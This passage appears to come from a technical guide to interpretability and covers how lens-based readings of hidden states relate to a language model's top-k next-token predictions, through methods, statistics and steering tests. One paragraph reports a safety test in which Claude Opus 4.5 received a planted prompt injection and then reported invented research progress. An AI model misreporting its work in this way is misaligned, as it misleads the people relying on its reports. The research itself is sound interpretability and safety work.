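score(C) = m · ⟨unit(norm(J_ℓ v_C)), norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)⟩

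where unit scales a vector to length one and m is the median length of the rows of W_U. The same rule applies to single tokens, so words and phrases can share one ranking. If v_C comes from a different layer than h_ℓ, a further step finds the vector at layer ℓ that has the closest effect under the lens.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using 2,400 prompts that hinted at a multi-token concept without naming it. On average, the concept reached the top ten at one or more middle layers for 36.6 percent of prompts. Replacing the Jacobian lens with the R-lens raised this to 54.5 percent. The rate was 21.7 percent for Template Lens, an earlier Anthropic method that needs a fixed list of concepts in advance. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates, it reached the top ten for 80 to 99 percent of prompts, so most failures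 came from the step that proposes candidates.

That stage uses the prompt, so the model could produce "black hole" from the hints alone. Only the score depends on the hidden state. The success criterion is also generous, since a concept can meet it at any middle layer.

One example shows what this could add to a log of predictions. A model answered that Noor was the youngest in both versions of a puzzle about people's ages, so its answers didn't show that one version contained a contradiction. Concept Lens found "contradiction between the statements" for that version and "youngest person" for the consistent one.

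### Descriptions in sentences

Even a list with whole phrases doesn't show how its entries are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together without any indication of which fact led to which. Natural language autoencoders, the technique behind the secret-word experiment described earlier, produce sentences instead. One model describes a hidden state in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the state from the description. Gurnee and colleagues note that such methods can express relationships that the Jacobian lens can't, but need much more computation and are more likely to include details that the state doesn't contain. They attribute part of this risk to training the two models together, because the second can learn to use invented details.

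Once J_ℓ has been computed, the Jacobian lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, so it's practical to run it at every position and generate the more compute-intensive descriptions only where its token list and the top-k list disagree. If a description includes a claim about what the model will write next, researchers can check that claim against the top-k list from the same position.

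## Relating projections to predictions across many positions

A researcher can compare a lens list with a top-k list by eye at one position, but that doesn't show whether a concept and the words for it generally occur together. Testing this takes one number from each record at every position. From the hidden state comes the projection onto the concept direction. From the top-k list comes the concept token probability:

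C_t = Σ p_t(i), summed over the tokens i in S

S is a fixed set of tokens that express the concept, and p_t(i) is the probability of token i in the list from position t. Shafran and Geva measure the expression of a concept the same way, but sum over the whole vocabulary.

The researcher first fixes the direction, the layer and the token set, then computes the projection and the token set's predicted probability at every position. The next step is to sort the positions into four cases (both numbers high, both low, or only one high) and correlate the two numbers at several distances. Fixing the layer in advance matters because a search over 32 layers and several distances will turn up a sizable correlation by chance. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), for example, selects a layer for each model by how well its emotion directions separate labelled validation texts.

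### Choosing the tokens

Shafran and Geva built token sets for 50 concepts. For each concept, a language model completed several hundred openings, such as "The main takeaway is", once expressing the concept and once neutrally. The concept's set contains every token that appears in its completions but never in the neutral ones. With this method, nobody has to judge which words count, but it lets in incidental words. If one frightened completion mentions a basement and no neutral one does, "basement" becomes a fear token. They derived their concept directions from the same completions. For a correlation study, it's safer to take the direction from one collection of texts and the tokens from another.

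A hand-picked list of tokens must account for variants of the same word. Qwen3-8B has separate tokens for "leaf" with and without a leading space, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) uses whichever is more probable. Adding the two probabilities gives their combined probability, since the model can write only one of them next.

Pooling is harder when a word belongs to several concepts. *Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026) pools next-token probabilities over 9,061 groups of synonyms for use in training. After "practice the following sun", one model gave "safety" and "protection" about 32 percent each, but the group containing both received only 5 percent, because the method splits each token's probability evenly among its groups and "safety" has 9 and "protection" 22. For tracking a single concept, it is better to count the full probability, about 64 percent here, although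 totals for different concepts can then add up to more than 100 percent.

Zheng and Shani also count a token if it is the first piece of a longer word in the group, so "safety" counts towards a group that lists "safetylines" but not "safety". Counting first pieces captures the longer words but adds false matches. The extent of the problem varies between models. Falcon3 has 23,992 single-token words in at least one group and Llama has 14,836, so their concept token probabilities aren't directly comparable.

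### Why the direction's own readout is a poor source

It's tempting to take the token set from the top of the direction's vocabulary readout. At the final layer, this makes a positive relationship partly true by construction. If w_i is token i's score in the readout, and normalisation is left aside, increasing the projection a while holding the rest of the state fixed changes the log-odds of the set at the rate

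d log(C / (1 − C)) / da = E[w | in S] − E[w | not in S]

Each E is an average of the readout scores, weighted by the current probabilities. If S consists of the readout's top tokens, every score in S is higher than every score outside it, so the rate is positive at every position in every text. In the customer-support example, the top token in the readout of "annoyed" was lookup_order. Raising the projection by 0.1 raises that token's probability from 0.637 to 0.661, and it would do so whether or not the direction had anything to do with annoyance. The same argument applies to a random direction, since it also has a readout.

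The correlation between projections and predictions across positions can still be weak or negative, because the rest of the state changes too. In the middle layers, the direction affects predictions less directly, but its contribution is still carried forward by addition, so the same problem remains.

Readout tokens also pose a practical problem. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that the readouts of emotion vectors in a Gemma model included word fragments such as "prou", emojis, words in other languages and tokens with no evident link to the emotion. Readout tokens are still worth logging, but the researcher should score them separately from the independently chosen set.

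### Tokens outside the list

If a concept token is missing from the top-k list, its probability is unknown but can't exceed that of the last listed token. Statisticians call such a value censored. Suppose a set has six fear tokens, and a top-20 list includes one of them at 0.020 and ends with a token at 0.003. The other five add at most 0.015, so the set's total probability, C, lies between 0.020 and 0.035.

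If none of the six were listed, C would be between 0 and 0.018. If none were listed at a position where the model is very confident and the list ends at 0.00001, C would be at most 0.00006. Recording zero in both cases treats them as equal, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Logging the chosen tokens at any rank, as described earlier, avoids the problem. With an existing log, the researcher can carry the upper and lower limits through the analysis and see whether the conclusion changes.

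The choice between raw probabilities and log-odds also matters. In the formula above, the change in C is the change in log-odds multiplied by C(1 − C), so the same change in log-odds moves C about 250 times as far at C = 0.5 as at C = 0.001. Correlations of raw probabilities therefore mostly reflect the few positions where a concept word was already likely, while log-odds give the other positions a fair weight.

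### The four cases in a small example

The table has two invented texts, one frightening and one polite. For simplicity, each word or punctuation mark counts as one token, and the fear set is "afraid", "scared", "terrified" and similar words. A projection is high if it is at least 1.5, and a concept token probability is high if it is at least 0.10.

| Text | Token read | Projection on fear | Concept token probability | Case |
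|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna | 0.2 | 0.01 | Both low |
| 1 | froze | 2.0 | 0.02 | Projection only |
| 1 | . | 1.7 | 0.01 | Projection only |
| 1 | She | 1.5 | 0.01 | Projection only |
| 1 | was | 1.8 | 0.45 | Both high |
| 1 | terrified | 2.6 | 0.01 | Projection only |
| 2 | Sorry | 0.3 | 0.01 | Both low |
| 2 | , | 0.1 | 0.01 | Both low |
| 2 | I | 0.2 | 0.03 | Both low |
| 2 | 'm | 0.4 | 0.35 | Prediction only |
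| 2 | afraid | 1.1 | 0.01 | Both low |
| 2 | we | 0.3 | 0.01 | Both low |

The counts go into a two-by-two table:

| | Probability high | Probability low |
|---|---|---|
| **Projection high** | 1 | 4 |
| **Projection low** | 1 | 6 |

A fear word was likely at one in five positions with a high projection and one in seven with a low one. The high-projection rate alone could suggest a stronger link between projection and prediction than the comparison supports.

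Positions with a high projection but no fear-related words among the top-k predictions will usually outnumber positions with both, because most next tokens are grammatical words even in a frightening passage. The opposite mismatch occurs with the polite "I'm afraid", where a fixed token set counts "afraid" even though it doesn't express fear in that context.

### Correlation at different distances

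The correlation at lag L pairs the projection at position t with the concept token probability at position t + L. Even at lag 0, this probability is a prediction for the next token, at position t + 1. Both positions in a pair must come from the same document, so a document with N positions gives N − L pairs.

| Lag | Pairs in the example | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 12 | 0.09 |
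| 1 | 10 | −0.02 |

With so few pairs, these figures only illustrate the arithmetic, but they show why lag −1 is worth computing. Lag −1 pairs each list with the state at the following token, so a researcher who forgot the one-position shift described earlier would report 0.46 instead of 0.09. In a correctly aligned log, a peak at lag −1 suggests that the projection mainly tracks words the model has already read.

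Lags of 0, 1, 5 and 20 are a reasonable choice for long texts. Shafran and Geva found that a state's effects build up over about nine positions, so a correlation at lag 5 could reflect this buildup. An equally strong correlation at lag 20 more likely comes from the topic, because a frightening story has high projections and fear words throughout.

Adding a direction at an earlier position can also affect a prediction more than adding it at the position where the prediction is made. Shafran and Geva used the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and calculated how much adding a direction for "green" at each position would raise the probability of "green" as the next word. Adding it at the word "green", seven positions before the end of the prompt, had 3.2 times the effect of adding it at the last position. A study limited to lag 0 would have measured only the effect at the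 last position.

### Where to set the threshold

The threshold of 1.5 in the example was arbitrary. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for a better choice in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*. They used images and texts in which people had marked the parts that contain a concept. Many marked tokens had projections no higher than those of unmarked ones. On one image dataset, even at the best layer, only about 40 percent of the marked tokens scored above the 98th percentile of the unmarked ones.

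That threshold works badly for rare concepts. If a concept is present at 20,000 of a million positions, about 8,000 of those would pass, along with 2 percent of the other 980,000, or 19,600. Only about 29 percent of the "active" positions would contain the concept.

Goldberg and colleagues found that the reliable signal for a concept came from the highest-scoring tokens. They called a concept present in a sample if at least one token exceeded a threshold, and they varied that threshold. For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5 to 10 percent of in-concept tokens passed. Lowering the threshold to include more of them also admitted too many other tokens. A fixed 10 percent rule beat the strongest alternative on seven of eight datasets. On one dataset of texts labelled with emotions, a threshold tuned on validation data gave an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of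 0.45, compared with 0.35 for the next best method. For sparse autoencoder features, however, the choice of threshold made little difference.

The rule is defined on tokens labelled as in-concept, so it differs from taking the top 10 percent of all positions. Sofroniew and colleagues highlighted tokens above the 90th percentile of a whole dataset. That works for displaying examples, but it would mark a tenth of all tokens as afraid, a tenth as angry and so on, however rare each emotion is.

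These results concern whether a concept appears anywhere in a sample. If such a threshold is used in a four-case table, at least 90 percent of the in-concept positions are labeled low, so "low" can't mean the concept is absent. Shafran and Geva avoid a similar problem by comparing the top quarter of their samples with the bottom quarter and dropping the rest. They also estimate the cut-offs on different contexts from the ones they sort, which is worth copying.

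### What else could produce the correlation

The token the model has just read can strongly affect both the projection and the prediction. After "scared", the state has a high projection on fear because of the word itself, and "to death" is a common continuation. Hidden states carry a lot of this local information. Wang and colleagues fitted linear probes that recovered how common a token is, with an R² of 0.89, and how probable it is given only the previous token, with an R² of about 0.83. The probes worked best on the third to fifth layers. The contribution of one more token of context was much harder to recover, with an R² of 0.16 to 0.18.

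The choice of layer helps separate the effect of the current token from that of its context. Sofroniew and colleagues compared prompts in which a user was feeling an emotion with prompts in which the user was not. At the emotion word, projections were similar for both in early layers, but in late layers they fell to nearly zero for the negated prompts. A more direct control is to compare positions with the same current token, such as "was" in frightening and ordinary texts. With enough data, the researcher can subtract each token's average projection and average log-odds before correlating the two measures.

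Neighbouring positions are also not independent observations. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) found that even when tokens receive random vectors, the vectors' correlation across positions closely follows that of the tokens themselves. If the correlation within each series falls off geometrically with distance, a standard approximation gives the number of independent observations that n positions are worth:

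n_eff ≈ n (1 − ρ₁ρ₂) / (1 + ρ₁ρ₂)

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the correlations between values at neighbouring positions, for the projection and the concept token probability respectively. With ρ₁ = 0.9 and ρ₂ = 0.5, a thousand positions are equivalent to about 380 independent ones. The formula leaves out differences between documents, which can be the larger problem. For a claim about stories in general, ten thousand positions from five stories are still a sample of only five stories.

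The researcher can compute a confidence interval for the correlation by resampling whole documents. With 200 documents, for example, the researcher draws 200 at random with replacement, recomputes the correlation from all their positions, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. Resampling single positions instead would make the interval far too narrow. As a further check, the researcher can first subtract each document's averages, which leaves only the part of the relationship that holds within documents.

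Random directions show how large a correlation the same procedure gives for no particular concept, but they still affect the output. Shafran and Geva found that small movements along directions made by subtracting averages had 90 percent more effect on the output than small movements along random ones. When comparing the best directions across contexts, they also avoided texts that already expressed the concept, because even random directions tended to promote it in those texts.

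A random vector is a weak baseline because hidden states vary a lot along concept directions. Better baselines are a direction computed by the same method with shuffled labels, or the direction for a different emotion. If the anger direction predicts fear words as well as the fear direction does, the result reflects unpleasant text in general.

### Two links to what comes next

Most published comparisons don't directly correlate a concept direction with a top-k list. The closest is a test of verbal report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. At the colon just before the answer, they recorded the Jacobian-lens scores and next-token logits of ten candidate answers. In the sport example, "Soccer" was prominent in a late layer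 of the workspace band, and the model answered "Soccer".

Gurnee and colleagues repeated this for 14 categories at three layers and computed Spearman correlations, which compare only the order of the candidates. The orders typically agreed closely, and more so in later layers. This design avoids several of the problems above, because all ten candidates come from the same position and so share the same current token, and the logits are available whatever the candidates' ranks. But a Spearman correlation over ten items has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so a single category can't establish much. Part of the agreement also results from the method, as they acknowledge, because they constructed the lens from effects on output tokens, and some increase towards the last layer is inevitable. Their experiments that swap one candidate for another are better evidence that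 the lens directions matter.

Sofroniew and colleagues compared emotion projections before the model's reply with projections averaged over the reply. They wrote eight prompts in which the user's feelings differed from those one would expect in the answer, such as one announcing an overnight drive after more than 24 hours without sleep. The model wrote 20 tokens in reply to each. Projections at the colon after "Assistant" correlated with the reply average at r = 0.87, compared with 0.59 for projections at the punctuation ending the user's message.

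The difference suggests that by the colon the state reflects the tone of the coming reply more than the user's mood. But there were only eight prompts, and the projection on "loving" rose at the colon in all of them. If the correlation pools different emotions, a vector that is high in every reply raises the correlation without helping to distinguish one reply from another.

Both sides of this correlation are projections, so it links a state to later states, not to a top-k list. The list at the colon would probably have shown very little, because the replies opened similarly even on subjects as different as chest pains and ancient honey. Six of the eight began with "I" or "I'm", and the other two with "That's" or "That". The emotional words came later, as in "I'm concerned about this decision". To extend the experiment to predictions, a researcher could correlate the projection at the colon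 with the average probability of concept tokens over the reply, using more prompts and resampling whole prompts.

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, come closer to using the recorded alternatives. They studied Llama-3.2 3B Instruct as it reasoned through multiple-choice problems. At each position in the reasoning, they took the most probable next tokens, sampled several continuations from each, and weighted the final answers by probability. This gave the distribution of answers the model could still reach from there. A linear probe on the hidden state at the eighth layer predicted that distribution with a loss of 0.11, compared with 0.85 for always guessing the most common answer.

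They also gave the same text to a different model, Gemma-2 2B Instruct, and trained a probe on its states to predict Llama's answers. The loss was 0.19. The text alone therefore accounted for much of the success, and the remaining gap is evidence of something specific to Llama. A study of projections can use the same control by checking whether another model's fear projection predicts the first model's fear words equally well. Both losses are probably too low, because the probes were tested on held-out positions from the same chains of reasoning, and positions in one chain resemble each other. The comparison between the two models is more reliable than either loss, although it covers only ten problems.

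## When a concept is active but missing from the predictions

Positions can fall in the "projection only" cell of the four-case table for several unrelated reasons. The model may use the concept later, or for another task. Its last layers may override an answer that earlier layers encoded. The concept may have no token of its own, or the model may represent it in another language or script. A property can also affect the prediction without its name appearing in any top-k list. These reasons call for different checks, and a log doesn't always show which one applies.

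Much of the evidence comes from the Jacobian lens, whose scores are also projections, but onto token directions instead of differences between averages.

### The concept is for later, or for another task

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. At "ook", just before the model wrote "edly" to finish "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes came near the top. At other layers, the list included words that describe the side task, such as "fruit", "imagine" and "thinking". In the final layers, the list changed to "edly". When the side task was to work out 3² − 2, the lists at the same position went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then "seven",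 and again ended with "edly".

A top-k list from "ook" would have "edly" at the top in both runs, and only the lens scores in a log would show that the side tasks differed.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test with many concepts under three conditions. Without instruction, the lens almost never ranked the target concept first. When they told the model to think about the concept, it appeared in a substantial share of trials, and more often in larger models. When they told the model to ignore it, the rate was lower but still above zero. "Don't think about X" suppressed the concept less than "ignore" did, and mentioning the concept could activate it almost as well as asking the model to focus on it. A high projection on "orange" could therefore mean only that the word occurred earlier in the prompt.

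A related test used 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, to compare a finished model with its base version, from before its training as an assistant. Both copied the sentence perfectly in every trial. The concept still reached the lens's top five somewhere in the sentence in nearly every trial, even when the models were told not to think about it. In the finished model, words beginning with "fail" also reached the top five in 93 percent of the don't-think trials and "damn" in 82 percent, compared with 17 and 30 percent in the base model. Neither appeared when the models were told to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret these words as a reaction to the failed suppression, but acknowledge that the instruction alone could have produced them.

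A concept can also stay out of the top-k lists until a question calls for it. In another experiment, the team told Sonnet 4.5 that a thought might have been planted in its hidden states and asked it to report anything it detected. When the team began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, the most probable next token was "elephant". The lens had ranked "elephant" near the top in the prompt itself, at the comma after "If so". A top-k list from that comma ranks continuations of the user's sentence, so "elephant" would almost certainly be missing from it. When the team added a different concept to the prompt's hidden states, the model usually reported that one, which supports a link between the concept at the comma and the later prediction.

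The same delay occurs in more ordinary messages. A version of the Tylenol message described earlier includes the words "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the lens listed "safe" and "maximum" for a dose of 1,000 milligrams, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for 8,000. The next word is "gone" at both doses, so a top-k list from "is" would show little about the danger. The base model's lens listed "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses, so the safety assessment at this position seems to come from the later training.

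Lists from later positions can often confirm that the model was holding a concept for later use. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, which applies a version of the Jacobian lens to models that read images, includes an example where the model had to describe a picture of a kite, a cat and a suitcase from top to bottom. "Suitcase" already ranked high in the middle layers when the text ended in "green", and again when it ended in "vintage". The word ranked first in the last layers just before the model wrote it. A log of top-k lists would show "suitcase" appearing a few tokens after the projection rose.

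Some concepts never reach the predictions. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then began its reply with the option it had rejected. Immediately after that option, "BUT" was prominent in the lens lists, much more than in the base model or when they began the reply with the preferred option. Sonnet 4.5 went on to argue for the imposed option in 88 percent of cases and ended its turn in 11 percent.

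Here the top-k lists would show whether "But" was ever a likely next token, which the written reply can't. If it never was, we still couldn't tell from the log whether "But" was active because the model overrode an objection or only because the word tends to accompany this kind of conflict.

### The answer is encoded but doesn't reach the output

Letter counting is a more direct test, because the next token is the whole answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers were split equally among 1, 2 and 3, and accuracy was close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma base models mostly gave one fixed answer, usually "1", while the LLaMA models spread their answers almost evenly.

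Linear probes did much better. From the hidden state at the word's last token, they recovered the right count more than 80 percent of the time in most layers, on words they hadn't trained on. The count was present whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. At the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, probe accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80 percent at every layer, so the model had apparently lost some of the information by that point.

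Datta and colleagues looked for suppression of what remained by applying the logit lens to about 100 prompts that a model got wrong and tracking the probability of its wrong answer minus that of the right one. In the final layer, the probability of the model's habitual answer rose by about 30 percent for Qwen2.5-3B and about 7 percent for LLaMA-3.2-3B. Both the attention and feed-forward blocks of that layer contributed in Qwen, while nearly all of the effect in LLaMA came from the feed-forward block. Larger models and instruction-tuned versions showed much the same pattern.

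This is weaker evidence of suppression than it looks. The team chose prompts that the model got wrong, so the gap had to be positive by the end. The logit lens is also unreliable before the last layers, so part of the late rise could come from the lens becoming accurate. A separate experiment that copied activations between prompts gives the claim some support. It found that one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B consistently pushed the prediction away from the right answer.

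In a log of this task, the top-k list at the end of the prompt would probably include the right count below the wrong one, since only a few numbers are plausible. The difference between their log-probabilities would show how close the model came to answering correctly. A probe at the word would show that the count was available there. These results would be consistent with suppression, but also with a count that never fully reached the last position, or with a strong bias toward answering "1" that outweighed the correct count.

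*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports a larger gap for questions about cause and effect. Ding and Zhang tested eight models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 80 questions from the CLADDER benchmark in which the prompt's evidence contradicts common sense, as in an imaginary world where smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a linear probe on questions whose evidence agrees with common sense, then applied it to these 80.

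| Source of the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the hidden state, best layer | 0.969 or higher |
| Logit lens on a middle layer | 0.500–0.583 |
| The model's own "Yes" or "No" | 0.350–0.525 |

The models' own answers were about at chance, or worse. The logit lens did little better, so the signal the probe found was not yet in a form that the unembedding matrix could turn into "Yes" or "No". Choosing the layer in advance changed the probe's score only slightly, and it stayed above 0.919.

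However, the probe may not be detecting the causal answer. The questions came in pairs, one asking whether A causes B and the other whether B causes A, and Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's labels partly coincide with the format of the question. A probe trained on one wording also did poorly on others, averaging 0.672 accuracy.

They therefore built stricter questions that separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. On these, the probe for Qwen2.5-14B and the model itself were both right every time, so the gap between them disappeared. These results show that a probe can read causal direction, but they don't show that the model fails to express it.

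Changing the answer format gives better evidence, because it needs no probe. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.988 when it had to choose between two arrows labelled A and B, one from cause to effect and the other reversed, but only 0.263 on a plain Yes-or-No question about the same facts. The model could evidently use the facts in the first format but not in the second, although the two questions are not quite the same. A top-k list from a single format would have been misleading about what the model could work out.

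Ding and Zhang also took 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong and replaced the late-layer state for each with the state from a matched common-sense question. This corrected 57.1 percent of them, while changing the state only along the probe's direction had no measurable effect. Because the replacement state came from another prompt, the result doesn't show that the model's own encoded answer could have produced the right word.

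### The concept has no token of its own

A fixed set of concept tokens can miss a concept that is plainly active. During a safety test, an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The lens at a position inside these results listed "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt" and "fraud". Claude ignored the results in its reply and reported invented research progress instead. The concept is a prompt injection, text planted to manipulate a model, but the lens could list only "prompt" and "injection" separately. Concept Lens avoids this problem for middle layers by scoring whole phrases, but the top-k list can't, because the model predicts one token at a time.

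Concepts from pictures spread over even more tokens. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* attributes this to the lack of an anchor, since "bicycle" enters the model as a word in a text, but a photograph of a bicycle contains no such token. In one example, Qwen3-VL-8B had to name the country from a picture of the Canadian flag. The table gives the ranks of several related tokens in the lens list for a late layer, just before the answer.

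| Token | Rank |
|---|---|
| "Canada", with a leading space | 1 |
| "Canada", without one | 2 |
| 加拿大 ("Canada" in Chinese) | 3 |
| "canada", with a leading space | 4 |
| "Canadian", with a leading space | 7 |
| "maple", with a leading space | 116 |

The study also rebuilt the Canada-specific part of the state by combining 25 token directions. "Maple" had the third-largest weight but ranked only 116th in the list, so a top-20 list would omit it.

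Adding inflections, aliases and translations to a concept's name produced a token set that included many more of the lens's top ten tokens. Sets chosen to reconstruct the hidden state did so more accurately, but fewer of their tokens were in the top ten. Sets of word forms are therefore better for matching a top-k list, and reconstruction sets are better for measuring what the state contains. Matching a word by its first token can cause false matches here too, because this model's tokenizer splits "bicycle" into "b" and "icycle" when no space comes before it, and "b" also begins many other words.

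At image positions, the lens ranked uninformative tokens such as "photo" and "image" near the top for almost every picture. Object names moved up only after the researchers subtracted the average state over ordinary photographs. A top-k list from an image position has little meaning because the model never outputs image tokens. The question alone can also put a concept in the lens list. For a question about a skateboard move, "grind" ranked ninth even when the image was blank.

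Language and script cause similar mismatches. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and it answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the lens listed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. Searching with a set of English tokens would find the concept in the lens lists but miss it in the top-k list, where it appears as 大. Adding translations to the set fixes this.

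Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) found in *The Latin Substrate* that models can also pass through a different spelling of the same word. They had Llama-2-13B convert the Malayalam word for "tiger", which sounds like "kaduva", into Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Between layers 20 and 40, the logit lens showed "ka", "adu" and "va" in Latin letters before Devanagari characters replaced them.

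To check how common this was, they measured the latent fraction, the share of generation steps at which a Latin-letter piece of the word had a probability above 0.1 at a given layer. Five models converted about 130 Malayalam words into each of five scripts. Latin-letter pieces appeared at appreciable rates in the upper layers for all five scripts, and these rates were higher than those an earlier study had found for translating or repeating words.

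The final top-k list would contain only the target script, and in newer models it might not be readable. Llama 3 splits Devanagari characters into bytes, so its lists contain fragments that many characters share. Gurgurov and colleagues therefore used the older Llama 2 for their example. They treat the logit-lens results as evidence that the Latin spelling is decodable, but not as direct evidence that the model uses it to produce the Devanagari word.

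### The property shapes the prediction, but its name never appears

Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 the same passage after two different questions. The passage ended where the grammar required an adjective. When asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" reached the lens's top ten at any position in the passage. When asked for the next word's part of speech, the model answered correctly, and words for "adjective" appeared at three positions. Similarly, "past" appeared in the lists when the question asked when a passage's events took place, but not when the model only had to continue the passage in the past tense.

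The property affected the output in both cases, since the model's next word always fitted it. A top-k list would also show this if the researcher looked at what its tokens have in common. Suppose a list has "unacceptable" at 0.30, "wrong" at 0.15 and "a" at 0.05. Adjectives then have a total probability of at least 0.45, even though the token "adjective" has a probability near zero. For grammatical properties, a concept token set should therefore contain the words that have the property, not the words that name it.

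Some properties affect the predictions even less. In another experiment, the model read text with line breaks at a regular width and continued it with breaks at about the right column, but the lens lists contained no numbers at any position in the prompt. When the team asked how many characters a line had, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens lists at twenty positions. When they asked only for the first letter of that number, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model never wrote one. The results were similar across eleven passages. When the model is simply continuing the text, a top-k list could reveal the line length only through a higher probability of a line break near the right column.

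A projection onto a direction for "the next word is an adjective", built from labelled examples, might be high after both questions, while a projection onto the lens direction for the word "adjective" would be high after only one. A log that records only one of these projections can't show whether the model fails to represent the property or represents it without activating the word "adjective".

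A concept's name can also be present without affecting the prediction. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens lists both when it had to name the language and when it had to continue the text. Replacing the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" changed the named language to French, but the continuation stayed in Spanish. A log of the continuation would show a high projection on "Spanish" alongside top-k lists full of Spanish words, but this wouldn't establish that the "Spanish" direction caused those predictions.

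### The word is present, but the concept isn't

Negation produces the opposite mismatch. In the comparison described earlier, Sofroniew and colleagues found that projections at the emotion word were about as high for "not feeling X" as for "feeling X" in the early layers, and differed only in later layers.

The two versions differed even in the early layers at "now", the end of the user's statement, but only in later layers at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply.

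A researcher who logs only early-layer projections would therefore count "I'm not feeling afraid" as fear. The top-k list can lead to the same mistake one token earlier, because a fixed token set counts the emotion words that are likely after "I'm not feeling", just as it counts the polite "I'm afraid". Using layers about two-thirds of the way through the model, as Sofroniew and colleagues did for most of their work, avoids the error in the projection. The researcher has to check the preceding text to avoid it in the list.

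Layer choice matters just as much when the emotion word is absent. The same study used 16 texts in which one person felt one emotion and a second person felt another, followed by a sentence that mentioned both people again. At a word such as "her", referring to a calm friend, the projection on "calm" was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones. The word has no emotional content, so activations logged only from early layers would not show the emotion, and a top-k list would show it only if the next few words expressed it.

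A sentence that denies fear and one that never mentions it could both have a late-layer projection near zero on the fear direction, and the same words could follow either. To distinguish them, a researcher would need a separate direction for the denial, built from negated and neutral examples.

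## Testing the link by changing the hidden state

A correlation between projections and predictions doesn't show that the model uses the concept direction, since it may be predicting the concept's words from other parts of its hidden state. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues found that projections on their "blissful" and "hostile" vectors correlated with the model's preferences about equally well at every layer, but adding the vectors strongly affected those preferences only in the middle layers. Projections logged at an early layer would therefore have predicted the preferences well, even though adding the vectors there had little effect.

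The direct test is to log the top-k list, change the state along the direction, log the list again and compare the two.

### Making the change

Steering adds a multiple of the unit vector to the state, and ablation subtracts the state's component along it:

steering: h′ = h + α v̂

ablation: h′ = h − (v̂ · h) v̂

The remaining layers then run as usual on the new state. In the customer-support example, the direction for "annoyed" is (0.6, 0.8), and the state (1.0, 0.5) has a projection of 1.0 on it. Ablating that direction leaves (0.4, −0.3).

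| Token | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after | Rank, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lookup_order | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.637 | 0.355 | 1 |
| escalate_case | 1.35 | 0.35 | 0.202 | 0.306 | 2 |
| ask_clarify | 1.00 | −0.10 | 0.142 | 0.195 | 3 |
| deny_request | −1.00 | −0.40 | 0.019 | 0.144 | 4 |

The ablation changes no token's rank, but lookup_order goes from 3.2 times as likely as escalate_case to 1.2 times as likely. A researcher who compared only the order would conclude that the ablation did nothing. Conversely, a tiny change can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost tied.

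A single token's log-probability can also be misleading. The logit of escalate_case fell by 1.0, but its probability rose because the logit of lookup_order fell further. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities avoids this problem, since it equals the difference between their logits.

The steered and unsteered runs need the same input tokens for their top-k lists to be comparable. If the steered model generates its own reply, it may produce a different word early on, and every later list then holds predictions for a different text. The researcher can compare the lists at the first position of the reply, or run both versions of the model over one fixed text.

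Adding a random direction of the same length, or the direction for another concept, shows how much of the change in output comes from disturbing the hidden state at all. Changes of the same length also affect the output by different amounts depending on their direction. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who described features partly by measured logit changes, therefore chose strengths that shifted the next-token predictions by a fixed divergence.

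### Comparing lists with different members

The usual measure of the total change is the divergence KL(p ‖ q), where p is the distribution before the change and q is the one after. The tuned lens also minimises this quantity. In the example it is 0.205. Calculating it requires every token's probability, but a top-k list has only a few, and steering often brings in tokens whose earlier probabilities were not on the list.

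A researcher can still calculate a lower limit on the divergence. Tokens that appear in both lists stay separate, and all other tokens go into one group, which gets the remaining probability in each run. With top-2 lists, the group has a probability of 0.161 before the ablation and 0.339 after it, and the divergence between the grouped distributions is 0.168. Merging tokens never increases the divergence, so the true value is at least that large. This doesn't work if the software has rescaled the lists to add up to one.

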